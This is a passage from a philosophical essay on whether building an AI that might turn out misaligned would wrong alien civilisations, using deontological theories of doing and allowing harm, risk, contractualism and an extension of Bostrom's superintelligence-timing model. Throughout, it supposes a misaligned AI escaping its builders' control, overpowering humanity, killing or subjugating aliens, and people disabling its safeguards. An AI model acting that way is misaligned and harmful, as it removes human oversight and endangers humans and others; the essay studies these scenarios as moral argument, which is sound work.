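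Woollard doubts that our present concepts settle the question. We treat drivers as doing whatever their cars do, and she suspects that this is partly a convention we no longer notice. We may have to negotiate similar conventions for autonomous machines, and these might treat the machine itself as the one doing harm. She rejects only the idea that no constraint applies. A driverless car taking a dying passenger to hospital must stop for a pedestrian trapped in the road, just as a human driver must. Her examples are cars on public roads, where people can change the rules after an accident. Humans have no such convention with the inhabitants of another galaxy, who would have no part in negotiating one.

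### A dangerous animal or a child who grows up to murder

If you release a hungry tiger in a town and it kills someone, you have done harm, and the tiger's choice of victim doesn't excuse you. But if you raise a child who commits a murder at 30, you have not killed anyone. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that a truly autonomous weapon resembles the grown child, because it learns from experience and can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He says that holding the programmers responsible for those choices would be like holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving their care.

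But Sparrow doesn't think such machines would be like responsible adults either. He compares them to child soldiers, who make real decisions but don't fully understand the moral significance of what they do. Their commanders don't fully control them, and it would be unfair to punish the children, so nobody is properly responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow expects the same to be true of autonomous weapons for the foreseeable future.

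His argument is about who deserves blame, not who does harm. It also leads him to oppose using the weapons. He thinks minimal respect for an enemy requires that someone can answer for the decision to kill him, and that sending out a killer nobody can answer for treats its victims like vermin. Aliens who have never fought us are surely owed at least as much respect as enemy soldiers, so if no one could be held responsible for an AI's killings, that would be a further objection to building it.

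A misaligned AI resembles the child in that people make and train it, and it may understand moral arguments as well as any adult. But most of the reasons for excusing the parents don't apply to its builders. Parents can reasonably expect their child to become a decent person because nearly all children do, whereas nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent machines. Other people also help educate a child and can stop it if it becomes violent. No one could stop an AI that is able to overpower humanity, so the decision to build it may be the last point at which any human has control.

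In these respects, the AI is more like the tiger. The comparison depends on what the builders have reason to expect, and would weaken if they had very good evidence that the AI was safe. It doesn't depend much on how intelligent the AI is. If parents knew that a child they were about to conceive had a one in ten chance of killing everyone on Earth, the usual excuse would seem weak, even if the child would be fully responsible for its crimes.

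### Failing to stop an AI that is already running

The builders might discover that the AI is misaligned while they can still switch it off. An example from Quinn suggests that leaving it running could be doing harm, even though their latest contribution to the deaths would be a failure to act, which looks like allowing harm. In the example, you are on a train to rescue five people when you see a man on the track ahead. You could stop the train by pulling a cord, but then you would be too late to save the five. Quinn held that you do harm if you let the train run on, because it is under your control and you want it to continue.

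Woollard agrees that people can do harm through objects without moving, but doesn't think control and intention explain why. If a log is rolling towards your enemy and you gladly let it hit him when you could have blocked it with a stone, you have only allowed the harm. If your car skids towards a pedestrian and you are too frightened to turn the wheel, you do harm even though you don't intend to. We identify drivers with their cars in a way we don't identify passers-by with logs. A company still operating its own AI is more like the driver than the passer-by.

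Once the AI has escaped, the builders may still have some chance of stopping it. They are then like someone who has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the person who will drink from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Nathan Hanna's view that such cases fall between doing and allowing harm. If the poisoner can either give the warning or save five strangers from drowning, she must give the warning, so her duty is stronger than an ordinary duty of rescue. But she may not run over an innocent person to deliver it, even if five people are about to drink the tea. By the same reasoning, the builders would have a stronger duty to stop the AI than anyone else with the same opportunity.

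People who remove safeguards are harder to classify. Foot's account implies that they allow harm, but the philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks it depends on whose safeguard it is. Suppose a firefighter puts a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building. An enemy who takes the net away kills the person who jumped. If the firefighter moves it to catch two others, he merely allows the death. A hacker who disabled another company's controls on its AI would resemble the enemy. If the company withdrew the controls, it might claim to be in the firefighter's position, but unlike the firefighter, it would have created the danger.

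### Deaths that the builders foresee but do not intend

According to the principle of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of a good result when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that result (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). People who build an AI to cure diseases might appeal to this principle, since the aliens' deaths would contribute nothing to the cures.

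It may not help the builders much that the harm would be a side effect. The walker's death in Rescue is also a side effect, because the driver would be delighted if the walker could jump clear, and most people still think the driver must stop. Doing harm is different from intending it. A person who runs someone over without noticing has killed them, while a person who watches a child drown in order to inherit a fortune has intentionally allowed a death.

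The AI's intentions may be worse than its builders'. If it dismantles a star for fuel, the inhabitants of its planets die as a side effect. But if it exterminates a young civilisation to prevent the creation of a rival AI, the deaths are a means to the AI's ends, though not to anything the builders want.

What the builders foresee matters more. Since Soares and Yudkowsky published their warning in 2025, no developer can plausibly call the danger unimaginable. A developer may honestly think the warning is exaggerated, but that is different from never having heard of the danger.

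Fewer developers are likely to have thought about aliens. But they don't need to know who the victims would be or where they live. Someone who fires a rifle into a dark wood can't excuse herself by saying she had no particular person in mind. Good reason to believe the wood was empty would make her less blameworthy, but she would still have done the harm if the bullet hit someone.

### Developers and those who could stop them

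If building the AI counts as doing harm, the constraint against killing applies directly to the people who decide to build it. Anyone else who could stop them has a reason to prevent others from killing. Foot and Quinn explained why the reason to prevent killing is usually weaker than the constraint against it by distinguishing negative rights, which protect us from interference, from positive rights to be helped. Kamm adds that someone you let die loses only a life they would have had through your help.

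Woollard's explanation gives a better idea of how much a bystander owes. She argues that our bodies and possessions would not really belong to us if we had to use them for others whenever that would do more good. We must sometimes make substantial sacrifices in an emergency that involves us personally, but these demands have to leave us mostly in charge of our own lives. She also thinks our permission to withhold money and other resources is much weaker than our permission to withhold our bodies. A citizen might therefore have to accept higher taxes to pay for AI safety, even if nobody could require her to risk her life for it.

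A reason that is weaker for each victim can still be strong when there are billions of victims and helping requires little sacrifice. The citizen's reason may be weak in practice because one vote or letter is unlikely to stop an AI project, but that would be just as true if only humans were in danger.

Foot's distinctions also suggest that some people who seem to be bystanders may be contributing to the harm, although none of these philosophers applies the distinctions to AI in this way. An investor who pays for the computers, or a manufacturer who supplies the chips, actively contributes to any harm the AI does and looks more like the arms trader. A donor who could pay for safety research but spends the money on something else only fails to prevent harm.

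A regulator who ignores a dangerous project fails to prevent it, while one who lifts an existing ban removes a barrier to it. The philosophers Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place removing barriers between doing and allowing harm, and argue that we must sacrifice more to avoid it than to avoid merely allowing harm. A regulator has also accepted a job preventing certain harms, so her inaction may be as serious as a lifeguard's. But her job is to protect her own public, so she may have no greater duty to distant aliens than any other citizen does, even if she is failing badly in her duty to humans.

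### Ruling aliens and taking empty stars

An AI could interfere with aliens without lowering their welfare. Suppose it destroys every advanced computer they build, but also deflects an asteroid that would have killed a million of them, so that their lives go better overall. If harm means a loss of welfare, it is hard to say the AI harms them, and the doctrine of doing and allowing does not obviously apply.

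The ideas behind the doctrine apply more easily. According to Quinn, a person's body belongs to them only if their say over what happens to it can override the greater needs of others. If others could use it whenever doing so would do more good than harm, it would belong to the community. Woollard extends this to possessions. A laptop isn't really mine if other people may use it whenever they like. In her terms, one person "causally imposes" on another by substantially affecting what belongs to them against their wishes. Destroying the aliens' computers imposes on them in this way, even if they end up better off.

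A constraint against destroying property is much weaker than one against killing, so the case against subjugation rests largely on its scale and permanence. These arguments also concern bodies and belongings, and would have to be extended to cover a whole society's right to govern itself. They are also harder to apply to an AI that never needs to intervene. If the aliens never tried to build a forbidden computer, the AI's machines could stay in their system forever without touching anything the aliens owned. The aliens would be about as free as a slave whose master never gives an order. Most people would still call that slavery, but a deontologist would need a theory of freedom as well as a theory of doing harm to explain what is wrong with it.

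Taking an unoccupied star system is different, because the AI usually imposes on no one. An AI that turned a lifeless galaxy into titanium cubes would violate nobody's rights. But it would violate rights if it took an uninhabited system where aliens from elsewhere owned mines or telescopes, or a system that turned out to contain animals.

The hardest case is a star system that aliens do not own but would have settled later. Most of those who would have lived there don't exist yet, and the living aliens lose an opportunity rather than a possession. An AI that took every star around an inhabited planet would be like a landowner who bought all the land around a village and fenced it off. The villagers could never leave, and many people would think the landowner had wronged them even though they kept everything they owned.

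## How strong is a duty not to harm aliens who may not exist?

Even if building an AI that kills aliens counts as killing them, its builders can't know in advance that it will kill anyone. The AI may be safe, never leave the solar system, or find only empty planets. Deontologists need to explain how constraints work under uncertainty anyway, because almost every act carries a slight risk of killing somebody. If constraints forbade every act with such a risk, we could hardly do anything, but if they forbade only acts that were certain to kill, we could do almost whatever we liked. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, notes that this dilemma tempts people to multiply each wrong by its probability.

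### A one in 400 chance of killing 10 billion aliens

Suppose that 10 billion aliens may live within reach of an AI, and that our choices don't affect whether they exist. The probabilities in this table are illustrative and don't come from any source. Each one is conditional on the events in the rows above it.

| Event | Our estimate | For an alien who exists within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Humans build a misaligned AI | 0.1 | 0.1 |
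| It expands far enough | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aliens are within its reach | 0.1 | 1 |
| It harms them | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.0025 | 0.025 |

The chance that the AI harms any aliens is 0.0025. If it kills all 10 billion whenever it harms any, the expected number of deaths is 25 million. The third row is the most uncertain, since serious estimates of the number of aliens range from zero to a great many.

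If an alien does exist within reach, its risk of being harmed is one in 40 (0.025), the chance that we build a misaligned AI that expands far enough to reach it and doesn't leave it alone. This is higher than one in 400 because our doubt about whether the alien exists doesn't reduce the danger to it.

### Weighting each wrong by its probability

A deontologist might forbid an act only when the risk of wrongful killing passes some fixed level, just as criminal courts convict only when they are sure beyond reasonable doubt. Lazar (2018) argues in *In dubious battle* that this approach faces insurmountable obstacles and that deontologists would do better to adapt decision theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. In *Duty and Doubt*, he develops this idea by asking how strongly our moral reasons would support or oppose an act for each way the world might be, then multiplying the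 answer by the probability that the world is that way.

The constraint against killing affects how strong those reasons are. Suppose we have as much reason not to kill one person as to save five. The 25 million expected deaths would then count against building the AI as heavily as 125 million expected rescues would count for it. The wrong might be somewhat smaller than this suggests if, as Lazar thinks, killing someone shows less disrespect when the killer thought the death was less likely.

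Lazar would permit a worse act if every better one required an unreasonable sacrifice from the agent. Giving up a profitable product is a real sacrifice, but it hardly seems unreasonable when the alternative is 25 million expected killings.

On this approach, it doesn't matter whether we start with our own estimate or with the danger to an existing alien. A one in ten chance that 10 billion aliens each face a one in 40 risk of death also comes to 25 million expected deaths.

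Deontologists still have to justify multiplying the weight of a reason by the probability that it applies. The usual argument is that people who maximise expected value get more of what they want in the long run, but this won't persuade someone who thinks the ends don't always justify the means. Lazar replies that weighting reasons this way is the natural default, and that anyone who departs from it should have grounds connected with the evidence. Tenenbaum thinks deontologists should not multiply at all, because constraints apply to kinds of intentional act, and risk changes which kind of act a person performs.

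Tenenbaum imagines a driver who could take a short cut across farmland where children often run about, too small for him to see from his truck. It would be wrong for him to take it to sell his wheat. But if he is carrying food to a famine at harvest time, when a strictly enforced rule keeps the children away, he plausibly must take it. Building an AI is more like crossing a field that nobody has checked and no rule keeps clear. We have seen no aliens, which is some evidence that advanced civilisations are rare nearby, but almost no evidence about alien animals. So even if we don't multiply the weight of the duty by the probability of harm, a developer would need a serious purpose to justify the risk.

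According to Lazar, ignorance weakens duties to help more than duties not to harm. A phone call from you could save somebody who will otherwise die in the next five minutes, but you have no duty to call because you can't know whom to ring. But if you kill someone by accident, you have breached a duty to that person even if you had no way of knowing, though you may be fully excused. So builders can't escape the constraint by pointing out that they don't know where the aliens live. This ignorance doesn't excuse bystanders from their duty to help either, because, unlike the caller, they can act without that knowledge by helping to stop a misaligned AI.

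### Could a developer ignore the risk?

Suppose a developer decides to ignore any outcome with a probability below 1%. She would ignore the aliens if she used the one in 400 figure, but not if she used the one in 40 risk to an alien who exists. She would need a reason beyond the threshold itself to prefer one figure to the other.

Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how we describe the possibilities. Lazar points out that we can keep dividing an outcome into smaller ones until each is unlikely enough to ignore. If the one in ten chance that aliens exist is split equally among a billion planets, and at most one planet has them, the chance of aliens on any given planet is only one in ten billion. A developer who considered the planets separately could dismiss them all. The same problem affects Floris's condition that future people have rights only if they are sufficiently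 likely to exist. Risk can also be divided among developers. Ten companies that each imposed a one in 4,000 risk could all stay below a threshold of one in 1,000, while together imposing a risk of about one in 400.

MacAskill and Mogensen make a different objection with a case called Button. Pressing the button will bring you a modest benefit, but it has a chance, just below the threshold, of killing one person. Just before pressing it, you learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people instead. Clearly, this should make you reconsider. A threshold that fell as the number of victims rose would avoid this problem, but it would bring back much of the weighting that thresholds were meant to replace.

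### What could an alien complain about?

Contractualists, such as T. M. Scanlon, ask whether we could justify our conduct to each person it affects. They disagree about how to judge this when the effects are uncertain. The *ex ante* approach bases a person's complaint on their prospects when we choose, while the *ex post* approach bases it on how things may turn out, including for whoever ends up worst off.

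If a million children receive a vaccine that has a one in 1,000 chance of killing each of them, each child can complain *ex ante* only about a small risk. But the vaccine will almost certainly kill some children, and *ex post* a child who dies can complain about losing their life. Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends the *ex ante* approach, while Rüger argues that contractualists should adopt an amended *ex post* one.

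Curran (2025) explains in *Longtermism and aggregation* that to judge an act *ex ante*, we have to pick out the same individuals whatever happens. This is easy with the children in Tenenbaum's example, since we could list them by name. A child who might be in the field might also be safe at home, so the chance that the field is empty improves that child's prospects. But if a planet is empty, the aliens who might have lived there don't exist at all, rather than being safe somewhere else, so they have no prospects to improve. This is a reason to base an alien's complaint on the one in 40 risk.

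A critic could ask why we should take the alien's existence for granted but not the AI's misalignment. If we took every fact for granted, each alien's risk of harm would be either zero or one. The best answer is that only someone who exists can have a complaint, but an existing alien can complain about being put at risk even if the harm never happens.

*Ex post*, the complaint belongs to any alien whom the AI would kill. On the version Curran describes, we discount this complaint by the chance that there will be such a victim, which here is one in 400. In the vaccine case, the *ex post* complaint was stronger than the *ex ante* one because somebody would almost certainly die. But the aliens all live or die together, so a larger population doesn't make a victim more likely. The *ex post* complaint is therefore only a tenth as strong as the *ex ante* one. The two would be equally strong if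 we were certain that there were aliens within reach.

### Would the same reasoning forbid ordinary life?

If we have to worry about accidentally killing strangers in the distant future, it may seem that we can hardly leave the house. MacAskill and Mogensen call this the Paralysis Argument. A drive to the supermarket can change which children other people have. Some of those children and their descendants will cause fatal accidents, and others will save people who would have died. Over time, the drive may cause and prevent thousands or even millions of deaths.

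MacAskill and Mogensen compare the drive to the supermarket to an imaginary game with the Dice of Fortuna, a pair of enchanted dice in a sealed box. You earn $1 if you shake the box. If the dice show a total below their average, someone's life will be saved, but otherwise someone will die. They think that standard deontological views forbid you to shake the box, because a chance of saving a life doesn't make up for a chance of killing someone. The drive looks like the same gamble on a much larger scale.

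If you stay at home, different people will be born and there will be as many accidents, but you will only have allowed them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that killing someone counts five times as heavily as letting someone die, and that a rescue counts the same whether you bring it about or allow it. If you drive, you cause 100 deaths and 100 rescues, which scores −500 + 100 = −400. If you stay at home, you allow 100 deaths and 100 rescues, which scores −100 + 100 = 0. The benefit of getting groceries can't outweigh that difference, so the argument seems to show that you should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen regard this as absurd and conclude that deontologists must give something up.

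A deontologist might reply that misaligned AI is different because we know how it could kill aliens and because it is not equally likely to save them.

Knowing how the harm would happen matters less than it may seem. The philosopher James Lenman argued that we should normally disregard effects that even an ideally conscientious person couldn't foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that a "foreseeable" effect can only mean one that is probable enough, which brings back the problems with thresholds. Not understanding how the Dice of Fortuna killed people also wouldn't make it permissible to roll them. The mechanism matters because it gives us a reason to expect more deaths if we build the AI than if we don't, whereas we have no reason to expect more deaths from driving to the supermarket than from staying at home.

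The lack of an equal benefit makes a much bigger difference. Driving scores worse than staying at home only because killing counts five times as heavily as letting die. If they counted equally, both choices would score zero. But if nothing else would kill or save the aliens, building the AI leads to 25 million more expected deaths than not building it. That is a reason against building it even if killing is no worse than letting die. A deontologist can therefore reject the Paralysis Argument without giving up her reason to protect the aliens.

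For example, she might say that we can justify the drive to everyone because it is as likely to help any given person as to harm them. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this defence, since it would also allow a community to buy the ambulance that runs people over in order to save its patients. But someone who accepts the defence can still object to the AI, because an alien in its path has worse prospects if we build it. If the AI were equally likely to save the aliens from some other disaster, this objection would fail. Even then, a deontologist who refuses to roll the Dice of Fortuna should refuse to build the AI.

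MacAskill and Mogensen suggest another way to avoid paralysis. The Paralysis Argument weighs an act's short-term benefits against its long-term harms, so it may not forbid acts meant to improve the long-term future. Those acts could include trying to prevent misaligned AI, but also building an AI that might harm aliens, if the developer sincerely expected it to secure a good future. However, if humanity survives longer, our descendants will cause countless accidents that would not otherwise have happened, and a deontologist worried about paralysis might wonder whether she is permitted to help cause them.

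### Tiny chances of enormous harm

One in 400 is not a tiny risk by ordinary standards. MacAskill and Mogensen's figure of about 100 road deaths a day in the United States implies that each resident has roughly a one in 9,000 chance of dying on the road in a year, and few people think that risk is too small to justify speed limits.

But the risk to aliens could be much lower. If the chance that there are aliens within reach were one in a million instead of one in ten, the chance that the AI harmed any would be one in 40 million. The expected number of deaths would be only 250 among 10 billion aliens, but 25 million again if the possible population were 10¹⁵. If we simply multiply deaths by their probability, a large enough population can make up for any low probability, so people could influence our decisions just by suggesting a larger alien population. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

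In *Anton's Game*, Lazar (2016) raises the moral significance of tiny probabilities when discussing the shortcomings of simple expected-value reasoning. Ignoring every tiny probability would bring back the difficulties with thresholds. A more modest response is to give less weight to probabilities that are mostly guesswork. Lazar describes a soldier who knows that his friends will be in danger if he doesn't join them at war, but who can't precisely estimate the probability that the war is unjust. Many people would give somewhat more weight to the danger to his friends, which he knows more precisely. Similarly, a developer might give more weight to well-tested medical benefits than to alien deaths whose probability nobody can estimate precisely.

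Lazar also thinks that we should be more averse to risk when the worst outcome is very bad. This would give the aliens more weight, while the other adjustment would give them less. The case for protecting aliens is much safer if it relies on a risk like one in 400 than on one in 40 million.

### Can many small claims be added up?

The figure of 25 million comes from adding the risks to 10 billion aliens, and some deontologists don't think we may add up people's claims this way. Curran illustrates their view with a man lying unconscious on a railway track. A bystander can stop the train, but this will make all its passengers slightly late. Many people think she must stop it, however many passengers there are. Nobody on the train suffers the combined delay, so it seems wrong to treat all those small complaints as one enormous one.

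Curran applies this to a philanthropist named Arthur. He can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or for AI security research that would reduce the risk of dying in an AI catastrophe from one in a million to one in two million for each of a country's 100 million citizens. The research would save an expected 50 lives. But if Arthur isn't allowed to add up the citizens' claims, he has to compare a patient who will otherwise die with a citizen whose risk would barely change, and the patient's claim is far stronger. Curran argues that most attempts to improve the far future face this problem. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, she concludes that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism.

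The aliens have stronger claims than Arthur's citizens. A one in 40 risk of death is 50,000 times as large as the reduction in risk for each citizen. The aliens also have a claim not to be killed, whereas Curran discusses claims to be helped. Even so, a human who will certainly die without a cure that only the AI can provide has a stronger claim than any single alien. If killing counts five times as heavily as failing to save, a one in 40 risk of being killed counts only an eighth as much as certain death from disease. On a view that compares claims one at a time, the human's claim would take priority even over the claims of ten trillion aliens.

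Developers also have less urgent reasons to build AI, such as profit and convenience. An alien facing a one in 40 risk of death has a stronger complaint than anyone could have about losing a more convenient product. One such alien would therefore be enough to outweigh these reasons, and the other 9,999,999,999 would add very little.

Some philosophers take a middle position, on which we can add up claims only if they are strong enough compared with the strongest rival claim. Saving ten people from quadriplegia might then matter more than saving one from death, but no number of late passengers could outweigh the man on the track. On this view, our doubt about the aliens' existence could be decisive. If a claim must be at least a hundredth as strong as its rival, and we set aside the extra weight of killing, a one in 40 risk of death would be strong enough to compete with certain death. All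 10 billion aliens would then count, but none of them would if the risk were one in 400.

It also matters whether we discount for risk before or after comparing claims. If we discount first, each alien has only a small claim. If we compare first, we consider the case in which the AI kills the aliens. Each alien then loses its life, just as the human patient would, so the middle position lets 10 billion deaths outweigh one, and we multiply by one in 400 afterwards. Lazar notices a related difficulty in choosing between helping someone who may die and helping many people who may get headaches. The first person might survive without help, and in that case we may count the headaches. If we add up reasons across all the possibilities, the headaches therefore weigh against a life after all.

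Limits on adding up claims are easier to accept for late passengers than for aliens. Each passenger would lose only a few minutes even if the delay were certain, whereas an alien's claim is weak only because we don't know whether the AI will kill it. If it does, 10 billion aliens will die. This won't persuade someone who refuses to add up even equally strong claims, but she will also find it hard to explain why killing 10 billion aliens would be worse than killing one.

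## How much do aliens add when every living human is already at risk?

A misaligned AI could kill all 8 billion humans, and nearly every view discussed so far counts that as a terrible harm to people who exist. A critic may therefore object that, on these views, if the danger to humans is already reason enough to prevent misaligned AI, the danger to aliens won't change what we should do.

That would be right if living people had nothing to gain from advanced AI. But an AI that turned out well might save many of them from dying of old age, so the risk to living people may be a much weaker reason to avoid misaligned AI than it first appears.

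### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to be built. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die on the operating table, but will probably die within months without surgery. Bostrom rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who puts down the revolver is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and these deaths will continue if nobody builds superintelligence.

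In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the probability that launching the AI immediately would kill everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. Even at a risk of 90%, the average person could expect 140 more years instead of 40. If medicine improved only modestly, so that success gave people 60 more years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if those years were also twice as good.

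Waiting might make the launch safer, so Bostrom also works out how long people should wait. Each person's yearly risk of death is 1/40 before the launch and 1/1,400 after a successful one. Safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year, so a risk that starts at *p*₀ falls to *p*(*t*) = *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*) after *t* years. Expected remaining life, in years, is then

*E*(*t*) = 40(1 − *e*^(−*t*/40)) + 1,400*e*^(−*t*/40)(1 − *p*(*t*))

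The first part covers the years before the launch. The second covers the years afterwards, for people who are still alive when the AI is ready and whom it doesn't kill. The best delay is the value of *t* that makes the total largest. Bostrom gives these results, among others:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
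| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate or slow pace. If research makes little difference, people die while they wait and gain hardly any extra safety. If research works very quickly, the AI soon becomes safe enough to launch.

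Other assumptions change the figures but not this pattern. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If people care 3% less about their lives with each year into the future, the best delay rises to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it falls to 6.7 years. If each extra year of life is also worth somewhat less than the one before, the best delay is 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is still about 21%.

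Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a working system to test. He therefore suggests moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He stresses that the models alone don't support any particular policy. For example, a badly designed pause could push development towards less careful groups or turn into a permanent ban.

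The models leave out aliens and the other "arcane" matters, which Bostrom considers relevant and important but harder to get to grips with.

### Objections to the human calculation

Some people who oppose slowing AI down reach a similar conclusion without a model. They argue that human extinction would be bad mainly because it would kill everyone alive at the time, and that this wouldn't be far worse than the same people dying of old age over several decades. In their view, anyone who thinks it would be far worse must care about the human species over and above its members, a priority they regard as speciesist. Such a person might delay a cure for ageing by a century, letting billions of people die, to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. These opponents of a slowdown still support alignment research, because an aligned AI would be more likely to keep existing humans alive.

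Existing aliens would give these people a different reason for delay. An alien whom the AI would kill is an individual with a life to lose, so protecting it doesn't depend on valuing humanity above individual people.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today and mostly counts their well-being instead of what they want. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also thinks Bostrom must take responsibility for publishing this analysis now while leaving future generations to later work that might never appear.

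Readers of the paper's online version raised similar objections. One pointed out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another argued that earlier generations would have gambled everything on a faint hope of immortality if they had reasoned this way. Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct, but he thinks its implications are worth working out because it might be one part of a more plausible ethics. He also noted that concern for relatives can also favor speed, because people who want more time for their children may want a faster cure for their parents.

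Another problem is how the model adds up years of life. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also be read as the expected proportion of humanity that dies. The model therefore treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept the second plan. The model shows when average life expectancy would rise, but not whether anyone may impose the risk. A deontologist can accept all of Bostrom's arithmetic and still say that launching the AI would wrong the humans it might kill. Someone who judges acts only by how existing people fare has fewer reasons to oppose a risky launch, so the aliens could make a larger difference to her.

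### Adding aliens to the model

The following calculation extends Bostrom's model and doesn't appear in any of these works. Let *k* be the number of years of life that aliens could expect to lose to a misaligned AI, divided by the number of living humans. Assume that a misaligned AI kills all humans, that nothing else we do affects the aliens, and that a year of life counts equally whoever loses it. Launching then increases the total years of life when

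(1 − *x*) × 1,400 − *xk* > 40

which means that

*x* < 1,360 / (1,400 + *k*)

Suppose the AI would kill 10 billion aliens on one planet, each with 50 years left to live. They would lose 500 billion years, which gives *k* = 62.5 years for each of the 8 billion living humans. We can include the aliens when calculating the best delay by subtracting *k* × *p*(*t*) from *E*(*t*). The last column of this table assumes an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year.

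| Expected number of such worlds destroyed | *k* | Highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 97% | 8 months |
| 1 | 62.5 | 93% | 1 year |
| 10 | 625 | 67% | 4 years |
| 22 | 1,375 | 49% | 7 years |
| 100 | 6,250 | 18% | 19 years |
| 1,000 | 62,500 | 2% | 46 years |

Counting one inhabited alien world makes little difference because each living human has so much to gain. With 22 worlds, the aliens' losses are nearly as large as all that humans could gain from success, and the acceptable risk falls by about half. With 1,000 worlds, the best delay is so long that about two-thirds of the people alive today would die before the launch. Under a person-affecting view that counts aliens, most living humans could then have to give up their chance of a much longer life.

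The first column gives expected numbers, which may be far smaller than the number of inhabited worlds within reach. Under the earlier illustrative figures, a misaligned AI had a one in 40 chance of finding aliens within reach and harming them. A single planet that may or may not have aliens therefore counts as a fortieth of a world and lowers the acceptable risk by about a tenth of a percentage point. An expected total of 22 would require 880 inhabited worlds within reach, if there were any.

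The number also depends on which aliens a view counts. If aliens have ordinary lifespans, *k* is probably close to zero for a strict presentist because of the distance limits worked out earlier, and a necessitarian can only be sure of counting victims in a small part of the Milky Way.

Long-lived aliens would also have more to lose. If 10 billion aliens each lost 1,400 years instead of 50, *k* would be 1,750 for a single world and the highest acceptable risk would be 43%. If each lost a million years, the highest acceptable risk would be about 0.1%.

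But the same is true of humans. Bostrom considers 1,400 years a cautious estimate and says mind uploading might allow much longer lives. If success gave every living human a million years, the acceptable risk would be 94% even with 1,000 worlds of aliens who each lost 50 years. If success gave humans only 60 years instead of 40, a single such world would reduce the acceptable risk from 33% to 16%. So the balance depends as much on how long each species could live as on how many aliens there are.

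Discounting at 3% a year would reduce the weight of a death 1,030 years from now by a factor of more than ten trillion, so the aliens would add almost nothing. But Bostrom uses this rate for people who care less about their own distant future, which is no reason to discount somebody else's death.

The table also counts killing an alien as no worse than failing to give a human the same number of years. If killing counts five times as heavily, we replace *k* with 5*k*, which lowers the acceptable risk from 93% to 79% for one world and from 49% to 16% for 22 worlds. This still only sums benefits and harms, so it leaves out the view that some killings are wrong even when the benefits outweigh the harms. It also leaves out the harm of subjugation, which may not shorten anyone's life.

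Aliens could matter most in a case that the table doesn't cover. Bostrom points out that a misaligned AI might not kill all humans, so the highest tolerable chance of misalignment might be above 97%, perhaps as high as 100%. Suppose a misaligned AI spared humans, gave them excellent medicine and then took the stars of other species. On a view that counts only years of life, living humans would have no self-interested reason to fear misalignment, and the harm to aliens would be the only reason to prevent it.

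### Consent to the operation

The operation in Bostrom's comparison is acceptable partly because the patient bears the risk, stands to gain, and agrees to the operation. Everyone on Earth would bear the risk of a launch and might gain from its success, although Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young and comfortable people. But the people who decide to launch may not have asked anyone else to agree.

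Häggström criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a complete ban, but thinks developers should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. One reader of the online paper complained that the patient's preferences seemed to play no part in the decision. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably has the final say, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the choice no matter who ought to make it. He added that the people and institutions that decide the outcome probably won't be the most legitimate ones.

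People who decide alone whether to deploy AGI may accept too much danger. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even greater risks. An elderly developer, for example, could have a strong personal reason to hurry.

Aliens are in a worse position than any human. They would bear some of the risk, and if the AI affected them only when it was misaligned, they wouldn't share in the benefit. They also couldn't agree to the launch, because they wouldn't know about it. If humanity is like a patient choosing risky surgery, aliens are like the inhabitants of a foreign city who might die if the operation released a deadly germ, and the patient can't consent to that risk for them.

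Doctors sometimes operate on an unconscious patient without consent because they can presume that the patient would agree to an operation in their interests. We can't presume that aliens would agree to the launch if it only makes their prospects worse. But they might have reason to accept some risk if an aligned AI would cure their diseases too, or protect them from another danger.

Häggström's majority would not solve the problem either. If 8 billion humans and 10 billion aliens were at risk, even a unanimous human vote would represent a minority of those affected. But we can't require the actual consent of beings nobody can contact, because that would give a veto to aliens who may not exist and could forbid any act with the slightest chance of affecting another planet.

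A more workable test is whether we could justify the risk to an alien who did exist. In the earlier illustration, such an alien faced a 25% chance of harm if humans built a misaligned AI. If the chance of misalignment were just under 97%, Bostrom's simple model would give a human about as many expected years with the launch as without it, but the alien would face a risk of almost one in four and get nothing in return. If the chance were 10%, a human's life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 1,260, but the alien could still complain of a one in 40 risk that brought it no benefit.

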